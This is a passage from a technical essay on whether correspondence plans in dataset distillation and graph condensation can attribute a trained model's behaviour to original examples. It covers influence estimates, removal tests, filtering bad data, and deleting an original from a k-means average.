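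Following both routes reproduces the true leave-one-out results. The points at (1, 1) lie exactly at their column's mean, so they have an effect only through the weight. If a method gives every synthetic example equal weight in training, it removes that route, and removing one of those points would change nothing.

The influence estimates from the previous section can also be split between the two routes. The estimate for removing (2, 6) was −0.48, of which −0.40 comes from moving the mean and −0.08 from reducing the weight. For (2, 2), the two parts are +0.40 and −0.08, which add up to the earlier estimate of +0.32.

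### What makes the result exact

The results match because the two originals in each column of this plan have the same x, and for a fixed x the loss gradient is linear in y. With half the squared error as the loss, a point's gradient with respect to the slope w is −x(y − wx). The average gradient of the two originals is therefore the gradient at their average, whatever the value of w, so the weighted synthetic set gives the same gradient as the originals both before and after a removal.

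Pairing the same four originals differently breaks this condition. Averaging one point at (1, 1) with (2, 2) and the other with (2, 6) gives synthetic points at (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 3.5), and a slope of 1.67. Removing the copy of (1, 1) that was paired with (2, 2) raises the slope by 0.04, while removing the other copy raises it by 0.27. Removing either copy from the original set would raise the slope by 0.09. The increases of 0.04 and 0.27 are therefore correct for a line fitted to this synthetic set, but wrong for a line fitted to the originals. Someone using two-step attribution needs to decide which of these two models to explain.

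The calculation also assumes that removing an original leaves the rest of the plan unchanged, which isn't true of optimal transport with equal column totals. In the six-number example, such a plan generates one synthetic example at 1, from originals 0, 1 and 2, and another at 9.33, from 3, 12 and 13. Removing 13 leaves five originals, so each synthetic example must now receive two and a half. Half of original 2 moves to the second column, and the new means are 0.8 and 6.4, whereas a fixed plan would have predicted 1 and 7.5. Removing 13 therefore changes the first synthetic example even though 13 had no share in it.

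Neural networks don't meet the linearity condition because their layers are nonlinear, so the gradient for an average of ten photographs isn't the average of their gradients. Training on GECC's synthetic nodes can therefore differ from training on the originals, even though the nodes are exact averages. Most distilled images aren't averages, and labels from a teacher network add a route of influence that the plan doesn't record. As with ordinary leave-one-out effects, the response also varies with the network's random starting weights.

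### A tested chain through two training stages

In *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, Chen, Si and colleagues (2020) tested a similar chain rule to trace a fine-tuned network's behaviour back to its pretraining data. That data can affect the final network only through the pretrained parameters, which have the same role in their formula as the synthetic set has here.

In one experiment, a network was pretrained to tell birds from frogs in CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned on the other eight classes. Individual pretraining images were removed, both stages were repeated, and the actual change in loss was compared with the estimated change. The correlation was 0.62 when fine-tuning left the pretrained layers unchanged. In a similar test on handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.47 but fell to 0.17 when the estimates left out the inverse Hessians, so multiplying gradients along the chain isn't enough.

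The correlation fell to 0.40 on CIFAR-10 when fine-tuning updated the whole network. Long enough fine-tuning could in principle erase all trace of the pretrained parameters, so Chen and colleagues added a small penalty to their formula that ties the final parameters to the pretrained ones. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) uses the same kind of link for language models. A synthetic set links the stages more firmly, because the second training run uses the synthetic examples throughout.

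Scoring all the pretraining images took 230 seconds on one GPU. But removing the 10% scored as most harmful raised accuracy only from 58.15% to 58.36%. Removing a random 10% lowered it to 58.08%.

### From behaviour to synthetic images

The first step takes little enough compute to measure directly, because a distilled set has so few examples. In *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) took sets of 100 images distilled from CIFAR-10 by four different methods. They left out each image in turn, retrained the network on the other 99 and recorded the change in loss on every test image. This requires about 100 training runs per set, which would take about three minutes at the speed of Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen's search through network designs.

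Yang and colleagues found that the effects were highly correlated between two random seeds, so they weren't just training noise. Yang and colleagues also replaced the other 99 distilled images with 100 real photographs and measured the effect of adding one distilled image. The results still correlated moderately well with the original effects.

Similarity was a poor substitute for these measurements, as it was in the language-model tests described earlier. Yang and colleagues compared each distilled image with the test images using features from a trained network. The distance between a distilled image and a test image correlated only very weakly with the distilled image's effect on the test image, although the most strongly affected test images tended to look somewhat similar to the distilled image.

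The effects were often specific enough to describe. One distilled image of a car mainly helped the network recognise yellow cars, and another helped it recognise cars in car parks. Yang and colleagues found these patterns by having a vision-language model describe the test images, then checking which descriptions were common among the images that each distilled image most helped the network recognise. The top ten test images for each distilled image always belonged to its class.

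Leave-one-out effects measure the effect of reducing a synthetic image's weight to zero. The chain rule also requires the effect of changing the image's pixels, and the regression shows how much the two can differ. The 2018 distillation method already calculates this kind of derivative for the loss on the original images by working backwards through training to each synthetic pixel. Using the loss on a single test image instead would give the missing factor.

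Two other findings from Yang and colleagues limit how well attribution through distilled images can explain a model trained on the originals. Adding 2 to 50 real photographs per class to ten distilled ones sometimes lowered accuracy, so distilled images don't behave like heavily weighted real ones. The distilled sets also seem to contain mostly what a network learns early in training. Networks trained on them predicted more like a network trained on the full dataset but stopped early than like one trained on a small random subset. An unusual photograph that matters only late in ordinary training could therefore strongly influence the original model but have almost no influence through the synthetic set.

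More recent evidence for the first step comes from synthetic data that was generated instead of distilled. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn to make predictions from tables by training on many artificial tasks. The task generator records how it made each task, including whether it hid values or added misleading patterns. Removing the 5% of tasks with the highest attribution scores and retraining lowered the average AUC on real tasks by 0.013, compared with 0.002 for random removal. Once the scores have identified a task, researchers can look up its provenance in the generator's records. Distilled images have no such record, so the second step has to be estimated for them.

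### From synthetic images to originals

For distribution matching, there is an exact formula for the second step in a simplified case. Dong, Zhao and Lyu (2022), in *Privacy for Free*, assumed that the network computing the features is linear. If synthetic image j starts as the photograph $r_j$, it ends at

$$s_j=r_j+\bar x-\bar r ,$$

where $\bar x$ is the average of all N originals in the class and $\bar r$ is the average of the M starting photographs. Giving original i more mass moves every synthetic image in the class by $(x_i-\bar x)/N$ per unit of ε. This resembles the rule for a weighted mean with a share of 1/N, except that the distance is measured from the class average instead of the synthetic image.

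The starting photographs are a large exception. With 5,000 originals and ten synthetic images, a starting photograph has a coefficient of about 0.90 in its own synthetic image and −0.10 in each of the other nine. Any other photograph has a coefficient of 0.0002 in each of the ten.

Real feature networks aren't linear, but Dong and colleagues found signs of the same imbalance in them. They trained models on distilled CIFAR-10 images and tried to identify the photographs the synthetic images had started from, using only the models' losses. With distribution matching and a synthetic set 1% the size of the original, they could tell these starting photographs from other originals about 82% of the time. When the synthetic images started as noise, their guesses about which photographs had been in the original set were right about half the time, no better than chance.

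Gradient matching is harder to describe because the originals' weights keep changing with the network. *Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations from Gradient-Based Learning of Non-Linear Tasks* (2026) derives a formula for a synthetic point after one update. Part of the formula is a sum over the originals, in which each original's weight depends on how the network's activation function responds to that original.

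Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Instances Are Equally Valuable*, estimate influence during distillation. Their method, influence-weighted distillation, scores each original by how much the distillation loss would change if that original had slightly more weight. This change combines the original's direct effect on the quantity being matched, such as an average gradient, with its effect on the network used for the comparison. The second effect disappears if that network trains only on synthetic images. Originals with higher scores then get more weight in the next update.

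With gradient matching and ten images per class, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.9% to 52.8%. For two stronger methods, IDC and PDD, the gain with the same number of images was less than one point. Deng and colleagues also found that training directly on the highest-scoring originals worked better than training on random ones, so the scores contain useful information. But the team didn't compare the scores with the effect of leaving an original out and distilling again.

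There is a more basic reason not to use these scores for the second step of attribution. They measure the effect of an original on the distillation loss while the synthetic images stay fixed, whereas the chain rule needs the effect on the synthetic images. For distribution matching, the score of original i is, apart from a constant shared by all originals,

$$2(\bar x-\bar s)\cdot(x_i-\bar x),$$

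where $\bar s$ is the average of the synthetic images (all in feature space). Once the two averages match, every score is zero. In the six-number example, distribution matching ended with synthetic examples at 4.67 and 5.67, which have the same mean as the originals. All six originals then score zero, yet removing 13 and distilling again would lower both synthetic examples by 1.57. During distillation, the scores are highest for originals that the synthetic set doesn't yet represent well. Deng and colleagues found high scores for bombers and helicopters, which are rare among CIFAR-10's aeroplanes.

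Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use influence to make the synthetic set in *Dataset Distillation by Influence Matching*. They train a network on the originals and save its parameters during training. From the gradients and curvature at these saved parameters, they estimate how far the final parameters would shift if all the originals were removed, and how far they would shift if the synthetic set were added. They then adjust the synthetic images and labels until the two shifts cancel out.

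This gave 72.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten images per class. On CIFAR-100 with 50 per class, it reached 57.4%, compared with 55.0% for DATM, a trajectory-matching method. That lead also depended on real starting photographs, learned labels and a schedule for choosing the saved points. Without these, accuracy was 52.2%.

Influence matching compares one total with another rather than matching individual originals with synthetic images, so it has the same problem for tracing as a method that compares averages. Calculating the estimate separately for each original could show that original's effect on the network, but wouldn't link it to a synthetic image. The theoretical guarantee is also weak for this purpose, because Tan and colleagues' bound on the estimation error grows with the fourth power of the number of training steps, and removing an entire dataset is a large change.

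### Synthetic images as a shortcut to attribution

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilled Datamodel with Reverse Gradient Matching*, use synthetic images to speed up attribution for a model trained on the originals. They divide each class into ten clusters of similar images and make one synthetic image for each cluster. The purpose of the synthetic image is to undo what the network learned from that cluster:

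1. Train the network on the originals and save its parameters along the way.
2. Pick an earlier and a later saved point. Compute the gradient for the cluster at the earlier one and the gradient for its synthetic image at the later one.
3. Adjust the synthetic image until its gradient points in the opposite direction to the cluster's, and repeat with other pairs of points.
4. To estimate the effect of removing the cluster, briefly train the finished network on the synthetic image and see how its predictions change.

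After trying many removals, Ye and colleagues fit a linear formula that gives each cluster a weight for a particular prediction, as datamodels do for individual examples. They replace each full retraining run with brief training on a few synthetic images, although making those images requires extra computation up front.

Searching in two stages saves more time. The search first finds the most influential class, then compares only the ten clusters within it. This requires 20 rounds of brief training instead of 100 for CIFAR-10, and 110 instead of 1,000 for CIFAR-100. But the search can miss an important cluster if its class as a whole has little influence. For example, it could overlook images like Koh and Liang's dog photographs, which helped a network recognise a fish.

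To test accuracy, Ye and colleagues chose the most influential cluster for each of 20 test images, then retrained the network from scratch without it. The table shows the average squared change in the prediction, multiplied by 100. Larger numbers mean that the method found a more influential cluster:

| How the cluster was chosen | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
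| By visual similarity | 6.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Koh and Liang's influence functions | 10.0 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| A faster version of influence functions | 10.4 | 6.5 | 3.9 |
| Distilled datamodel | 10.8 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

The distilled datamodel did best on all three datasets, though its lead over the faster influence functions is small except on CIFAR-100, and 20 test images is a small sample. Choosing the most similar-looking cluster worked no better than chance on CIFAR-10. The clusters did help, since the CIFAR-10 result fell from 6.8 to 5.9 when Ye and colleagues grouped the images by their order in the dataset instead.

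Each synthetic image comes from a known cluster of originals, so the clusters amount to a correspondence plan with equal shares. Ye and colleagues worked with groups because removing one photograph hardly changes a network trained on tens of thousands. But a CIFAR-10 cluster contains about 500 photographs, and all of them get the same score. The rule for moving a weighted mean can't separate them either, because the synthetic image was made by an optimiser and isn't their average.

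## Whether a correspondence identifies the examples that shape behaviour

If a correspondence plan could do the work of attribution, nobody would need the calculations in the last section. The argument for using a plan this way has three premises:

1. The plan records which originals went into each synthetic example.
2. A model trained on the synthetic set behaves like a model trained on the originals.
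3. An original's share in the plan measures how much it contributes to that behaviour.

If all three are true, the originals with the largest shares are the ones that shape the model.

The premise about origins is true only of generating plans, such as GECC's. Steering plans, such as those in PreGC and OPTICAL, record origins incompletely, and retrospective plans show only resemblance between synthetic and original examples. The other two premises can be false even if the record of origins is perfect.

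### Equal accuracy and different mistakes

Test accuracy is the usual evidence that the two models behave alike. On CIFAR-10, the classifier trained on 100 synthetic images from trajectory matching gets 34.7% of the test photographs wrong, while the one trained on all the originals gets 15.2% wrong. Exactly one of them is right on 19.5% of the photographs if the weaker classifier repeats all the stronger one's mistakes, and on 49.9% if they never get the same photograph wrong. The accuracies don't show where in this range the actual figure falls, but someone who wants to explain why a frog was labelled as a cat needs the two classifiers to agree about that frog.

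Equal accuracy wouldn't settle the matter either, because networks with the same accuracy can differ in which photographs they get right. Yang and colleagues found that networks trained on distilled images predict more like early-stopped networks than like those trained on random subsets, even though they compared only networks of about the same accuracy. For each distilled network, they kept only the 20 to 30 of 520 subset-trained networks whose accuracy was within one point of its own.

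The mistakes can also affect mostly one group. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) explains how this happens when a method matches class averages. Suppose 90% of a class has a feature value of 0, and the remaining 10%, from a different group, has a value of 10. The class average is 1, which is close to the larger group but 9 away from the smaller one. A classifier trained on data centred on 1 may do badly on the smaller group, which would barely lower its overall accuracy.

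Whether the models behave alike also depends on the type of model. *Secure and Explainable Fraud Detection in Finance via Hierarchical Multi-source Dataset Distillation* (2025) compares 11 types of classifier trained on real and on distilled fraud data. With distilled data, AUC rose by 0.045 to 0.107 for four simpler types, including logistic regression, and fell by 0.058 to 0.196 for more complex types, such as those based on decision trees. The gains are also differences in behaviour, since a model that outperforms the original must make different predictions.

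A stricter standard is to compare the final parameters of the model trained on synthetic data with those of the model trained on real data. Li, Ogawa and Haseyama (2026), in *The Composition Gap in Dataset Distillation*, found that closeness in parameters doesn't track accuracy well. They distilled two datasets separately, combined the results, and compared training on them with training on the combined real data. Reweighting the two synthetic sets brought the final parameters closer to those from the real data, but accuracy didn't detectably change. They conclude that fidelity to the original training and accuracy on new data are separate requirements.

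### Similarity as the effect of an artificial training step

Shares do not reliably measure contributions, because they reflect resemblance rather than effect. In the four-point regression, all the shares were equal, but the effects differed in size and even in sign.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, work out what similarity does measure. Take a model whose output is $w^{\top}\phi(x)$, with fixed features φ and adjustable weights w. Suppose a training step simply raises the output for example $x_k$, whatever its label. The weights become $w+\eta\,\phi(x_k)$, where η is the step size, so the output for a test example q changes by

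$$\eta\,\phi(q)^{\top}\phi(x_k).$$

Apart from the constant η, this is the similarity between the features of q and $x_k$. Similarity is therefore exactly the influence of an example under this artificial kind of training. Ordinary training uses the label $y_k$ as well. If the loss is half the squared error, the change is

$$\eta\,\big(y_k-w^{\top}\phi(x_k)\big)\,\phi(q)^{\top}\phi(x_k).$$

The extra factor is the model's error on $x_k$. It's close to zero when the model already fits the example, large when the model fits it badly, and negative when the output is too high. A plan whose costs come only from features omits this factor.

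*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested training data attribution methods on a small language model. Over four datasets, the linear datamodeling score averaged 0.08 for GTE-Small, a general-purpose text encoder, and 0.18 for LoGRA, a gradient-based method.

The difference between an example's origin and its effect is especially clear in the results for Tulu, a collection of 12 instruction datasets. GTE-Small and a compact version of LoGRA both found training examples from the same source as the test example with 76.6% accuracy, but their correlation with retraining results was only 0.01 for GTE-Small and 0.10 for LoGRA. Similarity was a better guide on a dataset of safe and unsafe responses, where GTE-Small and the full version of LoGRA both had a correlation of 0.27.

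Research on image generators gives similar results. In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), rankings based on visual similarity put plausible examples at the top, but did relatively poorly when the researchers removed the selected examples. Judging a trace by whether the top matches look right would not have revealed this.

### What a removal test of a plan would involve

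In a removal test, researchers retrain the model without the examples that a method ranks highest, and separately without a random set of the same size, then compare the effects. To test a correspondence plan, they would also have to remake the synthetic set after each removal, because the old one still contains information from the removed originals.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distill Gold from Massive Ores*, did the random half of such a test. They dropped random originals before distillation and looked for the largest share they could drop without lowering accuracy. These are their results for CIFAR-10:

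| Method | 1 image per class | 10 images per class | 50 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Distribution matching | 85% | 60% | 50% |
| Trajectory matching | 60% | 10% | 20% |

In a plan with equal row totals, 90% of the originals hold 90% of the mass. With gradient matching and one image per class, Xu and colleagues could remove that 90% of the originals without losing accuracy. The remaining 10% was a random sample, so it still contained all the common kinds of photograph. An original can therefore have a real share in a synthetic image and still be easy to replace.

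Some originals make distillation worse. Xu and colleagues also dropped originals on which a trained network had a high loss. With distribution matching and ten images per class, this raised accuracy on TinyImageNet from 12.9% to 17.5%. *Distill the Best, Ignore the Rest* (2024) reports that pruning originals by their loss almost always improved distillation on subsets of ImageNet. A plan with fixed row totals gives harmful and helpful originals the same total mass.

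Suppose a plan traces a synthetic cat mainly to 50 photographs. In a full test, researchers would remove them, distil again, train a new classifier, and check the behaviour they want to explain. The random set should also contain 50 cat photographs, because otherwise the plan could beat it merely by picking the right class. Removing a third set, the 50 cat photographs most similar to the synthetic cat by some simple measure, would show whether the plan is more informative than similarity alone. Each removal would need several runs because distillation and training both involve randomness. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) uses a similar design for image generators, with repeated retraining and a balanced random set for comparison.

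GECC would be a good method to test first, because condensing Reddit and training on the result takes only about six seconds. Removing each of the roughly 155 clusters in turn and repeating both steps would take about a quarter of an hour. However, the test could only compare whole clusters, because every post in a cluster has the same share.

Retraining a language model from scratch usually takes too much compute, so *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) relies mainly on the tail-patch score, which measures the effect of a little extra training on the top-ranked examples. It then uses full retraining to check this score.

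A removal test also supports conclusions only about removal. Li, Zhao and colleagues used a simple classifier of clothing photographs, for which they could calculate effects very accurately. Ranking the training examples by the effect of removing each one gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving each one more weight. The rankings differed because removal and added weight have different effects, not because of errors in the calculations.

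### A removal test with recorded origins

In October 2026, Bouadi and colleagues ran an experiment comparing recorded origins, attribution scores and the effects of removing training examples. They trained NanoTabPFN, a small network that makes predictions from tables, on 5,000 artificial classification tasks. The generator's records include whether each task had a shortcut (a misleading pattern that seems to predict the answer).

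The researchers kept the 5,000 tasks fixed, so a removed task couldn't come back in another form. After each removal, they retrained the network from scratch with the same number of updates, so that having fewer tasks didn't mean less training. They then measured its average AUC on 22 real datasets.

As mentioned earlier, removing the top 5% of tasks by influence lowered AUC by 0.013, compared with 0.002 for random removal. Removing the 5% with the lowest scores raised it by 0.003. Bouadi and colleagues also compared four ways of ranking the tasks. In this table, the "gap" is how much more AUC fell than after random removal:

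| Ranking method | Fall after removing top 10% | Gap | Shortcut tasks in top 5%, relative to all tasks | Gap among shortcut tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.012 | +0.008 | 1.60 times | +0.030 |
| TracIn | 0.005 | +0.002 | 1.81 times | +0.023 |
| TRAK | 0.004 | +0.001 | 1.10 times | +0.008 |
| Representation similarity | −0.002 | −0.005 | 1.00 times | −0.002 |

The two right-hand columns cover a different behaviour, the network's performance on real data with added shortcuts. TracIn put more shortcut tasks at the top of its ranking than influence functions did. But when Bouadi and colleagues removed only shortcut tasks, for the last column, removing the ones chosen by influence functions had a larger effect. TracIn was therefore better at finding tasks with the relevant origin but worse at finding those with the largest effect. This is the most direct evidence against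 inferring a task's contribution from its origin.

The effects are small, though, and the random results come from four runs, too few to give more than a rough idea of the spread. At 5%, these runs had a standard deviation of 0.004, and the difference between influence-based and random removal was 0.011, nearly three times as large. If the spread was similar at 10%, the gap of −0.005 for representation similarity is little more than one standard deviation, so it is safer to conclude that similarity did no better than random selection than that it did worse. Removing the top 10% by influence also had a slightly smaller effect than removing the top 5%, another sign that differences of about 0.001 mean little.

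The study tests whether a training task's effect on behaviour can be inferred from its resemblance to that behaviour or from its origin. Anyone using a transport plan for attribution has to make this inference, but the study doesn't test a transport plan itself. Representation similarity compares training tasks with the behaviour being explained. It has no marginals and involves no original examples behind the artificial tasks. The generator's records describe how a task was made but don't list its sources and their shares.

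### Agreement about similarity, disagreement about importance

Comparing two ranking methods directly takes much less compute than retraining. In November 2026, Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods on seven language models, each fine-tuned on five datasets. The methods used loss gradients, the model's internal states, separate text encoders or shared words. Schoenegger and Roth distinguished two kinds of alignment between methods. Representational alignment is high when two methods treat the same documents as similar to each other, and functional alignment is high when they rank the documents in the same order for a given query.

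Gradient products with and without a correction for curvature had high representational alignment, but their rankings had negligible correlation. Two methods can therefore give similar results about which documents are alike but different results about which ones influence behaviour. A correspondence plan depends on similarity because it is computed from distances between examples, while attribution requires estimates of influence. Rankings based on gradients and on text encoders also had almost no correlation.

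Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and only pairs of methods that used the same kind of information were consistently above 75%. High accuracy does not necessarily mean that two methods agree about the relative importance of documents, as Schoenegger and Roth interpret it. Their test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so a method that ranked every document in exactly the reverse order would score 100%. When accuracy is high but the average rank correlation is near zero, one method has probably reversed the other's order for some of the queries.

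This comparison involved no removal or retraining, so it can't show which ranking is right. Influence scores are also an imperfect standard. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, researchers taught a language model invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. With one document per fact, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. Keyword search did well in both cases because the facts contained distinctive words, while comparing the model's internal states did badly. A plan that disagrees with an influence score therefore isn't necessarily wrong, and removing the examples it identifies is a better test of the plan than checking whether it agrees with the score.

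*Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, 2026) also separates a text's origin from its usefulness for training. A classifier identified which of seven language models had written a passage about financial risk with 98.7% accuracy, but only 29.0% after another model rewrote the passages in a different style. Armstrong then repeatedly trained a model on half of its own output, choosing that half either by the source classifier's confidence or by how predictable the text was to another model. The two rules chose mostly different passages, but Armstrong detected no stable difference in how fast the resulting models got worse. With only five runs per rule, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it doesn't show that the rules are equally good.

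### Gradient costs, groups and shortlists

Defenders of correspondence plans can reply that transport costs don't have to be based on appearance. *TAROT* (Feng, Nie and colleagues, 2024) bases them on gradients, which include information about labels and the model's errors. It reduces each example's gradient to fewer dimensions, rescales the results so that no single direction dominates, and uses the distance between two examples as the transport cost. This distance predicted the results of retraining better than TRAK did for CIFAR-10 classifiers and for models that predict vehicle movement.

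Better costs would make a plan more informative, but its entries would still be amounts of mass. In the four-point regression, costs based on gradients would send (2, 2) and (2, 6) to different synthetic points, as their opposite effects suggest they should, yet both would keep the same mass. Adding a measure of each original's importance to the costs wouldn't help. If $r_i$ is that measure for original i, then with fixed row totals $a_i$,

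$$\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,(C_{ij}+r_i)=\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}C_{ij}+\sum_i a_ir_i .$$

The last sum is the same for every allowed plan, so it doesn't change which plan is best. *Gradient-Aware Optimal Transport for Flow Matching* (2026), which uses gradients to pair noise with training data for generative models, relies on the same cancellation. Only information about how a particular pair fits together can change the matching. An original's overall importance has to be measured another way, such as with the dual prices used by LAVA. Feng and colleagues also use these prices, instead of the plan's entries, to choose between their last few candidates.

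The features could instead come from an encoder trained to predict influence. Sun and colleagues started with GTE-Small and trained it on the results of fine-tuning a language model on 10,000 different subsets. The encoder's average correlation with retraining rose from 0.08 to 0.26, above LoGRA's 0.18. Similarity between these features is informative about effects because the encoder learned from those runs. If a plan used the features as costs, that information would still come from the encoder's training rather than from the plan itself.

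Another reply is that a plan may be more reliable for groups than for single examples. PreGC's success in transferring labels is evidence for this. Bouadi and colleagues found that influence scores were more repeatable when summed by task type. The rank correlation between repeated estimates was 0.85 for individual tasks and 0.91 for types. For representation similarity, it rose only from 0.70 to 0.72. Repeatable scores can still be wrong, however, and a group is useful for attribution only if its members have similar effects. *GUDA* (2026), which traces generated images to groups of training images, reports that visual similarity can compete with other methods at ranking the groups but is usually worse at identifying the most important one.

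A plan could also provide a shortlist for a slower method. For example, it could narrow 5,000 cat photographs to 500, and influence functions could then score only those. This works only if the shortlist contains the photographs that matter, and a plan that matches each class separately would leave out influential examples from other classes. Schoenegger and Roth recommend choosing a shortlisting method that uses the same kind of information as the final one, which favours gradient costs here. Someone could check a shortlist by scoring all the originals for a few test images and counting how many of the top 50 are on it.

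Finally, some people want to explain a dataset rather than a model's behaviour. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that can retrieve the training examples whose internal representations are most similar to that of its output. The paper calls this "similarity not causation" and makes no claim about influence. A correspondence plan can also be used without claiming influence. For someone asking which kinds of photograph a synthetic cat stands for, a generating plan gives the exact weights, and a retrospective plan gives an answer that depends on the chosen features. Either answer can be useful even if removing those photographs would leave the classifier unchanged.

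## Using a trace to inspect, filter and delete data

A trace can be useful even if it doesn't measure influence. Someone might use one to find out what an unreadable synthetic example contains, filter bad data out of a synthetic set, or delete the record of a person who has withdrawn consent. A rough list of contributors may be enough for inspection, but deletion requires a record of how the method made the synthetic set.

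### Reading the contributors to a synthetic example

A synthetic node in a citation network is a list of decimal numbers that nobody can read. To inspect it, one can list the originals with the largest shares in its column and read those instead. This works if a few originals account for most of the column. A simple check is the effective number of contributors,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i q_i^2},$$

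where $q_i$ is original i's share of the column. If two papers have half each, the number is 2, and reading both papers covers everything. If 1,000 posts have 0.1% each, the number is 1,000. A top-ten list would then cover only 1% of the column.

When the shares are this even, a random sample is more informative than a top-ten list. If 10% of the posts in a cluster are spam, a random sample of 30 posts has about a 96% chance of including at least one spam post.

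The meaning of a list of sources also depends on the kind of plan it comes from. GECC's synthetic nodes are averages of the listed papers (mixed with their neighbours' features), but a list from a retrospective plan contains only lookalikes. The leave-one-out tests that Yang and colleagues ran on distilled images need no list of sources. They show more directly what a synthetic image does for a model, but they don't show where the image came from.

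### Condensed sets as explanations of a model

*Globally Interpretable Graph Learning via Distribution Matching* (Nian, Chang and colleagues, 2023) uses a whole condensed set to explain a network. Its method, GDM, works on collections of small graphs, such as molecules, and makes a few artificial graphs for each class. While the network trains on the real graphs, GDM repeatedly adjusts the artificial ones so that the average features of each class match those of the real graphs. A chemist could then check whether the patterns in the artificial molecules make chemical sense.

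To test such an explanation, Nian and colleagues train a second network from scratch on the artificial graphs alone. They count how often it makes the same decision as the first network on test graphs, and call this model fidelity. They also check whether the first network assigns the artificial graphs to the right classes. These are some of the results with ten artificial graphs per class, in percent:

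| Dataset | Classes | Model fidelity | Artificial graphs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG (molecules) | 2 | 94.7 | 82.7 |
| BA-Motif (artificial patterns) | 2 | 91.6 | 100 |
| Graph-Twitter (comments) | 3 | 58.1 | 91.1 |
| Graph-SST5 (reviews) | 5 | 36.6 | 91.3 |

On Graph-SST5, the first network recognises 91% of the artificial graphs, but a network trained on them agrees with the first network only 37% of the time. So artificial graphs can look typical of their classes without containing most of what the first network learned. The MUTAG result is less certain because the test set appears to contain only 19 graphs. The result equals 18 out of 19, and the other fidelity figures for MUTAG also fit a test set of that size. One more disagreement would have lowered the result by five points.

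Fidelity directly tests whether two models behave alike, which accuracy can't establish, so anyone who explains a model with a condensed set should report fidelity. But GDM matches class averages, so it has the same problem for tracing as other distribution matching methods. It can show a pattern that the network associates with a class, but not which molecules the pattern came from.

### Filtering out bad originals

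Gong and colleagues suggest that traceability would let GECC's users easily filter out low-quality data by adjusting the condensed graph when the original data behind it is poor. They don't test this, and in their experiments with changing graphs they only add data.

There are two ways to remove an original example from the synthetic data. Suppose one post in a cluster of 1,000 is spam. Dropping the whole synthetic node would also throw away the 999 good posts. Recomputing the average without the spam keeps them, but moves the node by about a thousandth of the distance between the spam and the average. Neither method is likely to change a trained model much.

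Filtering matters more when clusters are small, as on Cora, where each synthetic node averages about two papers. GECC clusters each class separately, so a mislabelled paper is clustered with the wrong class. If it is unlike the other papers in that class, it may get a cluster of its own. The condensed graph then has a synthetic node with the wrong label and the same weight in training as any other node. A trace makes this error easy to fix because the node's column contains only one paper.

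A proper filter has to remove a paper from the graph and recompute the features of every node within two links of it. Removing only the paper's row from the assignment matrix isn't enough, because the paper's words also reach other synthetic nodes through its neighbours.

The plan also needs a separate method to identify the bad originals, such as LAVA, which is good at finding examples that don't belong. The scores that Deng and colleagues use during distillation would be risky for this because they tend to be high for originals that the synthetic set doesn't yet represent well. A frog mislabelled as an aeroplane could score as high as a rare but genuine helicopter.

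Poisoned examples, which someone plants to change a model's behaviour, are harder to find because they can look normal. A trace might help researchers work back from the bad behaviour to the originals that caused it. If leaving out one synthetic example stops the behaviour, the originals in its column are the first to check. To test this, researchers could plant known bad examples, clean the synthetic set using the trace, and compare the result with a set condensed without those examples.

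Once the bad original examples are known, the simplest remedy, which requires no planning, is to remove them and condense the remaining data again, as Xu and colleagues did with high-loss images. A trace saves work only if correctly updating the synthetic set takes less computation than remaking it.

### Deleting an original from an average

Suppose a synthetic example is the average of originals 7, 8 and 12, which is 9. The person behind original 12 withdraws consent. The new average is 7.5, and nobody needs to look at 7 and 8 to calculate it. For a cluster of n originals with average s, removing x gives

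$$s'=s+\frac{s-x}{n-1}=9+\frac{9-12}{2}=7.5 .$$

The trace only has to record which cluster 12 belonged to and how many members it had.

This removes 12 from the average but not necessarily from the synthetic set. Suppose k-means had divided six originals into two clusters, with 0, 2 and 5 in the other one. That cluster's average is 2.33. Original 5 belonged there because it was 2.67 away from 2.33 and 4 away from 9. After the deletion, it is only 2.5 away from 7.5, so k-means would move it:

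| | First cluster | Second cluster | Synthetic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 0, 2, 5 | 7, 8, 12 | 2.33 and 9 |
| Average updated | 0, 2, 5 | 7, 8 | 2.33 and 7.5 |
| Clustering repeated without 12 | 0, 2 | 5, 7, 8 | 1 and 6.67 |

Both synthetic examples are wrong after the simple update, even the one in which original 12 had no share. The assignment of original 5 still depends on the deleted data.

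In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) define deletion strictly enough to rule this out. The result after a deletion must have the same probability distribution as the result of running the algorithm from scratch without the deleted example. They took up the problem after UK Biobank, a medical database with half a million participants, told researchers that some participants had withdrawn.

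Their first method rounds the averages to a grid at every step of k-means and saves the state of each step. When a deletion request arrives, the method checks whether removing the example would have changed any rounded average. If it would have, or if the example was a random starting point, the method clusters the remaining data again. Otherwise, the synthetic examples can stay as they are.

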